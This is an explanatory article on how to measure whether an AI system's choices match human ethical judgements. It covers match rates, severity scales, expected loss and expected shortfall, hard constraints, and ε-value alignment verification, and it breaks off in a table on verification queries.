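# Measuring how closely an AI system's choices match human ethical judgements

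## What a measure of moral agreement has to capture

As a measurable quantity, value alignment is the degree to which an AI system's choices agree with the moral judgements of a stated group of people. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it. Some add up a system's departures from human judgement, giving more weight to the bad ones. Some infer the moral weights behind people's choices. Others place moral cases in a space where similar cases lie close together, or statistically compare the preferences of people and language models. All these methods need a record of human judgements to compare with the system's choices, and a rule for turning the difference into a number.

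"Value alignment" is also used more loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. It proposes treating value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, which may describe the engineering well but doesn't define a quantity to measure. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) comes closer to doing so. It calls a system "X-ethical" to the extent that its behaviour, across the contexts its designers intend, is consistent with an externally supplied moral standard X. The degree rises with the proportion of consistent behaviour. If X is the judgements of a particular group, this gives a measurable definition of value alignment. A moral violation is then a choice that the group judges wrong, or worse than an alternative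 the system had. Its severity is how bad it is, expressed as a rank or a number.

### Verdicts, ratings, rankings and reasons

The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of decisions in which the system chooses what people judge right. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues computed it in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) on 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgement. For each scenario, three people judged a question such as whether an act was wrong or an excuse was reasonable, and the majority verdict was the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it on 88.3% to 88.9% of scenarios.

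The human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, so the models appear to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the two figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure measures agreement between pairs of annotators, while the models' figure measures agreement with a majority. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, 88.1% agreement between pairs implies that a typical annotator sides with the majority roughly 94% of the time. That rate is slightly inflated because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, so a fair benchmark for a model lies somewhere between 88.1% and 94%. An overall rate can also hide much lower agreement on one type of question. Gemma 12B, a small open model, matched people on 78.5% of all items but on only 50.5% of those that asked which of two options was better for overall welfare, which is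 about the rate expected from random guessing.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts of this kind, as a binary choice, a point on a rating scale, a pick among several options or free text. Fifty-two of the papers scored the answers against a reference standard.

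Ratings allow a finer comparison because they measure how far off a system is. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) computed the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the survey score for every country and topic, using public answers from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Several models made large errors on political violence, suicide and stealing property, while drinking alcohol, contraception and divorce were easier to predict.

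When people choose between two actions, researchers can compare proportions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the likelihood that a model picks an action with the share of participants who picked it. The study classed cases as favouring the rule-breaking action (above 0.6), favouring the rule-abiding action (below 0.4), or ambiguous (in between). Claude 4.5 and the GPT series agreed with people fairly well on these classes but were far more confident than people were. The study also compared rankings, to check whether the changes of context that most affected people's judgements also most affected the model's. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B did well on this comparison but badly on the plain verdicts.

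Reasons are the hardest thing to compare, and 33 of the 69 papers in the survey asked for them. In one item used by Machidon and colleagues, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas all the models called it morally wrong. The emphasis also differed across all the items about duties and excuses, where annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The individual moral principles they chose are weaker evidence of a difference, because people who agree on a verdict often disagree about the reasons. In these items, the overlap between the annotators' principles and the models' was only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap among the annotators was only 0.265.

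### Whose judgements

The human judgements used for comparison can come from a national survey, a panel of experts or an internet forum, and these sources may disagree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* used five annotators with a broadly Central European background. One paper surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues used expert judgements on eight vignettes in medical ethics. Baum treats the choice of whose judgements to use as a separate dimension of alignment, its "constituency", which may be an individual or a collective.

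In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used judgements from a single community, the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a personal conflict and others say who was in the wrong. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements. To keep models from reciting remembered threads, they had a model rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This makes the test cleaner, but the sample is no longer typical even of the forum.

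Their measure compares the share of people who found a behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did, rather than comparing majority verdicts. For each dilemma, they asked the model the same question as many times as there were human judgements and recorded the difference between the two shares. The average difference was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of several models. The models did well when people were nearly unanimous, but the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people split almost evenly. The GPT models tended to repeat one answer, usually "acceptable".

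A match rate does not show how divided people are. Suppose 60 people in 100 find an act acceptable and a model says "acceptable" every time. The model matches the majority perfectly, but its distance from the distribution of opinion is 0.4. Whether that counts against the model depends on its use. Following the majority may be reasonable for a system that must choose one action, but a system that gives advice could convey that people disagree.

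### Agreement is not correctness

None of these comparisons establishes what is right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the philosophical distinction between facts and values to explain why studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what ought to be done, since people could be mistaken. A system scored against the verdicts of a slaveholding society could match them 100% of the time by endorsing slavery. Similarly, perfectly predicting people's answers to maths problems, errors included, would not make a program competent at mathematics.

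The comparison with arithmetic works up to a point, but Snoswell and colleagues argue that much of ethics has no answer key because reasonable people may disagree. They prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within acceptable bounds, which only 10 of the 69 papers they examined did. Machidon and colleagues likewise call their majority label a practical point of comparison, not moral ground truth. A good score also doesn't show how a system reached its answers. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) fault earlier evaluations for concentrating on predicting verdicts rather than on moral reasoning. In a 2026 *Nature* paper described by UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham), May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that current tests don't prove moral competence.

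A statement such as "this system matches the judgements of group X in 89% of cases" is an empirical claim about a system and a group, and it can be true even if the group is wrong. The claim that the system ought to follow the group needs a moral argument, which data on agreement can't provide. Agreement is still worth measuring, because if a system departs from what nearly everyone judges right, somebody should find out why, and it takes a measurement to notice.

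### Two systems

A match rate leaves out how serious each departure from human judgement is. Suppose two systems, A and B, each make 100 decisions. A departs from human judgement in ten minor matters, such as giving a curt reply or not returning a small favour, each with a severity of 1. B departs from it once, in a grave matter such as leaving an injured person without help, with a severity of g.

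The match rate is 90% for A and 99% for B, so B comes out ahead. These rates would be the same whether B's single violation was as trivial as any of A's or was a killing. Once severity counts, whether B still leads depends on g and on how a method adds up ten small wrongs to compare them with one large one.

### Utilities, losses and scales

Accounting for severity requires numbers for how good or bad outcomes or acts are. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better ones, while a loss function assigns higher numbers to worse ones. Weisstein's *Loss Function* gives the general form L(a, θ), which is the loss from taking action a when the true state of affairs, unknown to the decision-maker, is θ. The crudest version is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. The match rate is one minus the average zero-one loss, so using it to measure severity assumes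 that all violations are equally bad.

The valid uses of such numbers depend on the kind of scale they form. The standard classification, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), distinguishes scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information they carry.

- On an ordinal scale only the order means anything, as with the hardness of minerals: a lie is worse than turning up late.
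- On an interval scale differences mean something too, but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius: the step from lateness to a lie is as large as the step from a lie to a theft.
- On a ratio scale the zero is fixed and multiples make sense, as with length: a lie is three times as bad as lateness.

A method that only ranks violations by severity cannot meaningfully average them, because ordinal numbers record only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles, each with even odds. One yields an ordinal utility of 2 or 4 and the other 0 or 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it look better than the first. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal data, often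 fruitfully, but warned that the results are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Interval numbers are harder to obtain. The textbook chapter *Utility* warns that if we just ask people to estimate their utilities, the answers will most likely be arbitrary. The classic alternative uses gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they find it exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. The method assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. It also gives a scale for only one person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people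 can give identical answers even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. Anyone who pools severities across a group therefore has to add an assumption about how to compare different people's scales.

The zero point also matters when a method adds up different numbers of violations. If lateness scores 1 and a lie scores 3, two instances of lateness total 2, which is less than one lie. An interval scale permits adding 2 to both scores, but then two instances of lateness total 6, which is more than the lie's 5. Measuring every violation from a blameless choice, fixed at zero, avoids this problem. Stevens's example of time shows why this works. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but the periods between them form a ratio scale. Severity can also form a ratio scale, provided people can say how far an act is from a blameless one and not just which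 of two acts is worse.

### Four questions for every method

How far one can rely on a method's score depends on what counts as a violation, how severity affects the score, whether someone must supply utilities beforehand, and what human data the method has been tested against.

The match rate counts any departure from the reference verdict, usually the majority's, as a violation. An act that everyone condemns therefore counts the same as one that 55 people in 100 would have decided differently. The measure also implicitly assumes that all violations are equally severe. Much of its appeal is that it needs no utilities, since verdicts are far easier to collect than a scale of how wrong each act is. Human data are plentiful, but researchers use them to score the systems, not to test the measure, so the data do not show whether people who saw the full records of A and B would agree that B had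 behaved better.

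## Expected ethical loss and the worst violations

Deciding whether A or B behaved better means combining how often each system goes wrong with how badly. The obvious way is to calculate each system's expected ethical loss, which is the average severity of its violations over all its decisions, with each violation weighted by its probability. This construction is standard in decision theory, though the name is not an established term. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected ethical loss uses severity instead of utility, so a lower figure is better.

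The calculation uses three quantities:

- p(s), the probability that the system faces situation s;
- π(a|s), the probability that it chooses act a in that situation, since some systems respond differently on different occasions;
- ℓ(s, a), the severity of choosing a in s, with blameless choices at zero.

Expected ethical loss is then

L = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ℓ(s, a).

The inner sum is the average severity in one situation, and the outer sum averages this over all situations, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations concern medication, and in 5% of those it gives dangerous advice with a severity of 20. This advice adds 0.02 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.02 to its expected loss.

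Philosophers and regulators use similar quantities. Olsen (2018), in *Subjective Rightness and Minimizing Expected Objective Wrongness*, proposes a theory of what people ought to do when they are uncertain. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) point out that the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and that a British standard on robot ethics has a similar definition. But they distinguish harms from wrongs. Someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody may have done wrong without doing harm, and a severity rating based only on damage would be zero. The formula above assigns severity to the act in its situation, so people can rate the recklessness itself.

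Raters then need to know what the system knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson's case of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. She can prescribe a safe drug that brings partial relief, or one of two stronger drugs. One is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. If a perfect cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the safe drug falls 10 short of the best outcome. Each stronger drug falls short by 0 or 200 with equal probability, so its expected loss is 100. A scorer who only checked which drug turned out best would mark a stronger drug as correct half the time and would never mark the safe drug as correct.

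### How the result depends on the severity scale

In the example of A and B, each of the 100 decisions has a weight of 1/100. A's ten violations of severity 1 give it an expected loss of 10/100 = 0.10. B's single violation of severity g gives it an expected loss of g/100. B therefore does better if g is below 10 and worse if it is above 10.

A ranking of severities establishes only that g is greater than 1, so B's loss could be 0.02 (if g = 2) or 0.50 (if g = 50). A ranking would settle the comparison only if one system had no more violations than the other at or above each severity level. That condition fails here because A has more violations overall, while B has the only grave one.

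Only some changes to the numbers reverse the result. The table starts from g = 12, and every change in it keeps the violations in the same order of severity.

| Change to the severities | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| Multiply all by 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Add 1 to every decision, including blameless ones | 1.10 | 1.12 | A |
| Add 1 to violations only | 0.20 | 0.13 | B |
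| Take square roots | 0.10 | 0.035 | B |

Multiplying every severity by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every decision, changes both losses in the same way. So does adding a different number in each situation, provided it applies to every act available there, because both systems face the same situations. Raters can therefore measure an act against a blameless ideal or against the best act available without affecting the comparison. (ε-value alignment, a condition on systems that act over many steps, also measures from the best achievable result.) But adding a number only to violations penalises A ten times and B once, and taking square roots of the severities shrinks B's grave violation while leaving A's minor ones unchanged.

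A nonlinear severity scale can also be a deliberate moral choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory requires better outcomes to have higher utilities, but doesn't require an outcome that is twice as good to have twice the utility. Someone who thinks averaging gives grave violations too little weight could square the severities. With g = 8, this would raise B's loss from 0.08 to 0.64 and leave A's at 0.10. So whoever sets the severities has to decide both how much worse one violation is than another and how much extra weight to give the worst ones.

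*Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) illustrates how much can depend on such a number. A self-driving car at a red light can wait, or drive on and risk a crash. At first, its utility function counts only time: the utility of a journey is one divided by its duration, and a crash counts as a journey of duration M. Lopez-Miguel sets M to infinity to "maximally punish" running the light, but this gives a crash a utility of zero, which is no worse than never arriving. By this formula, a car whose journey would take 50 minutes without stopping, or 51 if it waits at the light, should drive on whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

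Lopez-Miguel then adds a separate penalty for injuries, equal to M times the chance of a crash, and works backwards to find M. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 classifies risks by frequency and severity. To keep crashes in its "remote" category, Lopez-Miguel wants the car to stop once the chance of a crash reaches 5 in a million, which requires M to be above 78.4. This is a workable way to set M, but the result reflects how much risk engineers will accept, and nobody was asked how bad a crash is. The example also uses no real data.

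### Estimating how often violations happen

Even if people agree on the severities, p(s) and π(a|s) are hard to estimate. A test may contain far more emergencies than the system will encounter in use. If the situation in which B fails makes up one decision in 1,000 instead of one in 100, B's expected loss falls to g/1,000. If A's loss is unchanged, B is the better system if g is below 100.

Finding π(a|s) takes repeated trials, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful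 answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% on a single answer but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling, so two models that look equally safe on one attempt can differ over many. Another model, not a person, judged whether each answer was harmful.

A request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 adds little to L unless the answer is very bad. But as Angell and colleagues point out, even a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query means about one harmful output a day if the model gets a million such queries daily.

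Small tests can miss these cases. If B has a 1% chance of committing its grave violation at each decision, a run of 100 decisions will contain no violation about 37% of the time. B would then appear to have an expected loss of zero, however large g is. A, with a 10% chance of a minor violation at each decision, would almost always commit at least one in a run of the same length.

### Looking only at the worst cases

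An AI system's average ethical loss can be low even if it commits one terrible act, provided it behaves well in most cases. Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, averages the loss over only a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, proposed it as a replacement for value at risk, which banks then used to measure how much they might lose. Value at risk is the smallest loss among that worst 5%. According to *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), regulators have since adopted expected shortfall for setting banks' minimum capital.

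The expected shortfall of a sample is the average loss over a chosen fraction of its cases, counted from the worst. The worst 5% of A's 100 decisions are five minor violations, so its expected shortfall is 1. B's worst five are one grave violation and four blameless choices, so its expected shortfall is g/5. With g = 8, B has the lower mean (0.08 against 0.10), but A has the lower shortfall (1 against 1.6). Value at risk would be useless here because it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and B's figure would still be 0 if the grave violation were a killing.

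The verdict also changes with the size of the fraction.

| Worst share of decisions | A | B, with g = 8 | B does worse if g is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 10 |

With a share of 1%, only the single worst decision counts, so a ranking of severities is enough to compare the systems. Any larger share in the table requires numerical severities. Expected shortfall also shares part of the mean's dependence on the scale used. Acerbi and Tasche require that multiplying all the losses by a positive number multiplies a risk measure by that number, and that adding a constant to every loss shifts the measure by that constant. Expected shortfall meets both conditions, so neither change affects the comparison, but squaring the losses or taking their square roots can reverse it.

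The tail average leaves out everything beyond the worst 5% of decisions, so A could commit minor violations in all 100 decisions and its 5% shortfall would still be 1. Adding easy cases can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose someone adds 100 decisions that both systems get right. The worst 5% now consists of ten decisions, so A's shortfall is 1 and B's, with g = 8, is 0.8. B now ranks above A, although neither has changed its behaviour. The mean falls by half for both systems, so their order on that measure stays the same.

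When a system's violations are rarer than the chosen share, the tail average is just the mean divided by that share. B's 1.6, for example, is its mean of 0.08 divided by 0.05. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is another name for expected shortfall). A tail measure therefore adds information only about systems whose violations are more common than the chosen share. It can also take many test runs to estimate, because most runs never reach the steps at which the worst failures occur. Bourigault and colleagues concentrate testing on the steps whose uncertainty most affects the tail average. On simple simulated tasks, this needed only a quarter to a half as many queries as complete runs to reach the same accuracy.

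The choice between measuring the mean and measuring the tail is partly a moral one. *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article from the London School of Economics, suggests a reason to prefer the mean. A designer sets the behaviour of many cars or nursing robots across thousands of similar cases, so the expected total of the consequences seems to be what matters. Over a million decisions, A would accumulate a total severity of about 100,000 and B, with g = 8, about 80,000. Totals at that scale depend little on luck, so caution about a single unlucky outcome is a weak reason to look at the tail.

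That argument depends on the assumption that wrongs to different people add up. On some moral views they don't, or they do only up to a limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists judge moral rules by whether each individual could reasonably reject them, and typically deny that many small claims can outweigh one much weightier claim. Someone with this view could prefer A even if they knew both totals exactly. Expected shortfall fits the view only roughly, because it still averages the grave violation with whatever else falls into the tail.

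It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) computed both kinds of average for eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, rated each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the researchers combined these ratings into one risk score. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower average over its worst 5% of prompts (3.499 against 3.782). This was the only pair whose order changed, and the study could not reliably separate many of the models with neighbouring scores.

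In their abstract, Abhishek and colleagues report more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar means. Their table of overall risk scores doesn't support this, since models whose means were within 10% of each other differed by at most about 13% in the tail. The larger gaps are between models whose means also differ greatly, and the size of those gaps depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale they prefer, Llama 3.1 405B's worst cases are about five times as bad as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On their scale from 0 to 1, the two models score 0.998 and 0.772, a ratio of 1.3. They describe the scores as meaningful only for ranking, which makes averages hard to interpret. They also didn't calibrate the scores against human judgements.

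"Worst cases" can mean the worst prompts or the worst responses to each prompt. *SHARP* looks at the worst prompts, with one response to each. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a model to improve the worst fraction of its responses to each prompt. A system that gives a terrible answer to every prompt 1% of the time has the same expected loss as one that always gives a terrible answer to 1% of prompts. But the second system's failures are probably easier to find and fix, because they always occur on the same few prompts.

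### Expected Moral Shortfall

In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) aim to keep systems that decide on university applications and loans from making the morally worst decisions, without losing much accuracy. They construct a moral score for each case from the features already in the data, because application records contain no moral ratings.

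The score combines terms from three traditions in ethics. It takes the severity, utility and duration of the consequences from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; the intention behind the act from deontology, which is about duties and rights; and the principles that the act upholds or violates from virtue ethics. The user gives each tradition a weight, α, β or γ. Someone who leans towards consequentialism might choose 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while Aijaz and colleagues suggest 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for principlism, an approach from medical ethics. The score is the sum of the weighted terms, each positive if it counts for the act and negative if it counts against it. A clearly positive score means the act is morally right, a clearly negative one means it is morally wrong, and a score near zero is a grey area. The threshold between these categories, τ, starts from a default for the field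 and changes with the spread of the terms in each case.

The first dataset has 770 graduate applicants, some of them added artificially to balance the outcomes. The severity of a rejection is the average of the applicant's entrance test score and college grades. The effects of rejection count as lasting longer if the applicant has research experience. The better the applicant's scores, statement and references, the more fairness and merit count as upheld. They count as violated if an applicant with passing scores was rejected. Intention comes from the applicant's statement and research experience. The moral score is therefore largely another measure of academic merit.

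The second dataset has 32,582 loan applications. The severity of a refusal is the size of the loan divided by the applicant's income, and utility is higher when the loan is for education or medical needs. The principles-upheld term is 1 for applicants who have never defaulted, 0.5 for defaulters with high incomes and 0 for defaulters with low incomes. Many people would object to scoring high-income defaulters above low-income ones.

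Aijaz and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier without any moral term: logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forest, support vector machine and deep neural network. For comparison, they overrode the classifiers' decisions with a fixed rule based on the moral score, and trained a random forest that gave morally important cases more weight. Their own method adds the Expected Moral Shortfall to the neural network's usual training loss. The parameter λ sets the weight of this moral term relative to accuracy, and θ sets the share of morally worst cases that the term covers.

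| Version of the neural network | Accuracy on admissions | Accuracy on loans |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| Moral shortfall, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Moral shortfall, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| Moral shortfall, θ = 1.0 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Overridden by the moral rule | 57.86% | 69.46% |

With θ = 0.05, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets. Giving cases moral weights lowered the random forest's accuracy much more, from 95.57% to 79.40% on admissions and from 93.11% to 82.17% on loans. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that their method adds moral consideration with little loss of accuracy. They also say that covering all the cases makes the network behave almost like the overridden one, which is true for admissions, but on loans the two are ten points apart.

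These figures measure how well the classifiers predict outcomes, so they show how much accuracy is lost by adding the moral term, but not how much more ethical it makes the decisions. A small loss of accuracy could also mean that the moral term hardly changes the decisions. The study reports no separate score for moral quality. It assumes that the overridden classifiers are the most ethical because they follow the moral score exactly, but this is justified only to the extent that the score measures moral quality well.

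The printed formula has problems too. It is

EMS = min over τ of [τ + (1/(1 − θ)) × the average of max(τ − EJ, 0)],

where EJ is the moral score. In standard expected shortfall, for scores where low values are bad, the first τ has a minus sign. With a plus sign the expression keeps falling as τ falls, so it has no minimum if τ can take any value. The factor 1/(1 − θ) is the usual one when θ is the share of cases outside the tail, but here θ is the share inside it. At θ = 1.0, a setting for which the study gives results, the formula divides by zero. The code may well do something more sensible, but the formula as printed can't be what produced those results.

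Aijaz and colleagues did not test the severity scores against human judgements. They chose the mappings at their own discretion and say another user could reasonably choose different ones. They acknowledge that many datasets, such as those in medicine or business, may have features that are hard to translate into moral terms. They say an ethicist or team of ethicists would have to choose the mappings and parameters in any application with serious consequences. But the scores would then reflect the judgements of only a few experts. For this to count as value alignment with a stated group, the scores would also have to match how severe that group thinks the decisions are.

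### Violations that no benefit can outweigh

However large g is, enough minor violations will add up to more. Many people think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are different in kind, and that no amount of good elsewhere makes up for them. A hard constraint rules such acts out. If B's violation were of this sort, B would fail without anyone having to choose g, and A would rank above B even if all 100 of A's decisions were minor violations.

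This is simple only when everyone knows which acts break the constraint. Almost anything one does carries some small risk of killing somebody, so forbidding every such risk would rule out driving a friend to the airport. A natural fix is to allow an act if the risk is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections: any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

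A thought experiment by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrates the second objection. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and shooting a skier is the only way to save the group below him. The constraint permits killing deliberate attackers but not innocent people, and either skier may be innocent because he is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permissible, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

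Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. Critics answer that this would permit exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold, even if at least one of them would almost certainly suffer serious harm, but forbid exposing one person to a risk just above it. The problem is acute for automated systems because they make so many decisions. A system with a 0.1% risk of a grave violation per decision has a 63% chance of committing at least one over 1,000 decisions.

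Another approach gives every system two scores, one for grave violations and one for everything else, and uses the second only to break ties on the first. A then beats B for any value of g. But this ordering requires reducing the probability of a grave violation no matter what else gets worse, a consequence the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fanatical. A system with a 0.999% chance of a grave violation would beat one with a 1% chance, even if it treated everybody badly the rest of the time.

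Finite numbers can avoid this if lesser considerations have a ceiling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% can be, if it saves enough lives. Similarly, if minor violations could add up to no more than 5 and g were 8, B would be worse than A however many minor violations A committed. But once A had reached the ceiling, further minor violations would not increase its loss. The total would also no longer be a sum over decisions, so one could not calculate it by scoring each decision separately and taking the average.

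The moral term in Expected Moral Shortfall is weaker than any of these, although Aijaz and colleagues describe it as applying hard constraints to the worst cases. Because λ is finite, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the moral penalty. Only their overriding rule works as a hard constraint, and it enforces whatever the feature mappings imply.

Some philosophers would object even to a ceiling or a separate score for grave violations. Rathje, in *Learning When Not to Measure*, argues that Kantian ethics and utilitarianism disagree about whether values can be compared quantitatively at all. On such a Kantian view, assigning a killing a very large severity may produce the right verdict but misrepresents why the killing is wrong.

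## Alignment over sequences of decisions

Expected ethical loss scores each decision separately, but a choice may cause harm only several steps later. If a care-home robot leaves a box in a corridor, nothing bad happens until a resident trips over it, and the outcome is much worse if the robot then keeps working instead of calling a nurse. Researchers have proposed two measures that account for whole sequences. One compares what a robot achieves, by a human's standards, with the best it could have achieved. The other measures whether a rule moves the world towards states that people prefer.

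Both treat the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. The standard model of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), which also has:

- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action;
- a reward function R(s), which assigns each state a number for how good it is;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less (a reward one step away counts γ times as much, and two steps away γ² times);
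- a distribution of starting states.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in state s, V^π(s), is the average total discounted reward for a robot that starts in s and follows π. V*(s) is the highest value any policy could achieve from s.

### ε-value alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy ε-value aligned if, under the human's reward function,

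V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state s.

If ε is zero, the policy is exactly aligned. Because the condition covers every state, its result can differ from an average. Suppose a robot looks after a care-home resident who is either fine (reward 0) or on the floor after a fall (reward −1 per step), and γ is 0.9. While the resident is fine, the robot can work carefully, which causes no falls, or carelessly, which has a 5% chance of causing one at each step. After a fall, the robot can call a nurse, who gets the resident up by the next step, or leave the resident there. In 1% of shifts, the resident starts on the floor.

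The best policy is to work carefully and call the nurse, which gives a value of 0 if the resident is fine and −1 if not. Robot C works carefully but never calls the nurse, while Robot D always calls the nurse but works carelessly.

| Shortfall from the best policy | Resident fine | Resident on the floor | Average over shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot C | 0 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Robot D | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

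With ε = 1, D passes and C fails, although C's average shortfall is about a fifth of D's. C would still fail even if only one shift in a million started with a fall. This protects people in rare situations, but it can also fail a robot because of a state that will never occur.

Under this approach, a moral violation is an action with a lower long-run value than the best one available, and its severity is the difference between the two values. Leaving the resident on the floor has a severity of 0.9, because it adds one more step there, discounted once. C does this at every step, so its discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, as in the table. A single careless step has a severity of only 0.045. In general, a policy's shortfall in a state is the expected discounted sum of the severities of its actions from that state onward, so this measure extends expected ethical loss to sequences.

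The condition covers the worst starting state but not the worst outcome, because V^π(s) is an average over everything that might happen next. A robot with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of 500 has a shortfall of 0.5, so it meets the condition when ε = 1.

The choice of ε also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but raises C's shortfall to 90. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) therefore divides a policy's average shortfall by that of a policy that picks actions at random. C then scores 22% and D 107%. So D does slightly worse on average than a robot acting at random, even though it is ε-value aligned with ε = 1.

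### Testing a robot with a few questions

Calculating a policy's value in every state requires full knowledge of the policy. Brown and colleagues instead wanted one short set of questions that could test any robot, like a driving test. The set should be as small as possible while keeping the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned one fails below chosen limits.

The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. They also assume that the robot's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. For example, in a small grid world representing an island, the human's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for ordinary ground and −50 for water.

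The tester checks whether the robot's reward function favours the same actions as the human's, not whether the weights are equal, since doubling all the robot's weights, for example, would not change its behaviour. Wherever the human's reward function makes one action optimal and another not, the robot's must also favour the optimal action, which gives a linear inequality that its weights have to satisfy. A robot whose weights satisfy all the inequalities is exactly aligned. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and on the island two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather go to the goal than cross more ground, and whether it would rather cross ground than water.

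The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. In the table, d is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and a trajectory is a sequence of states.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | Can it prove exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 | Yes |
| The rewards of particular states | At most k | Yes |
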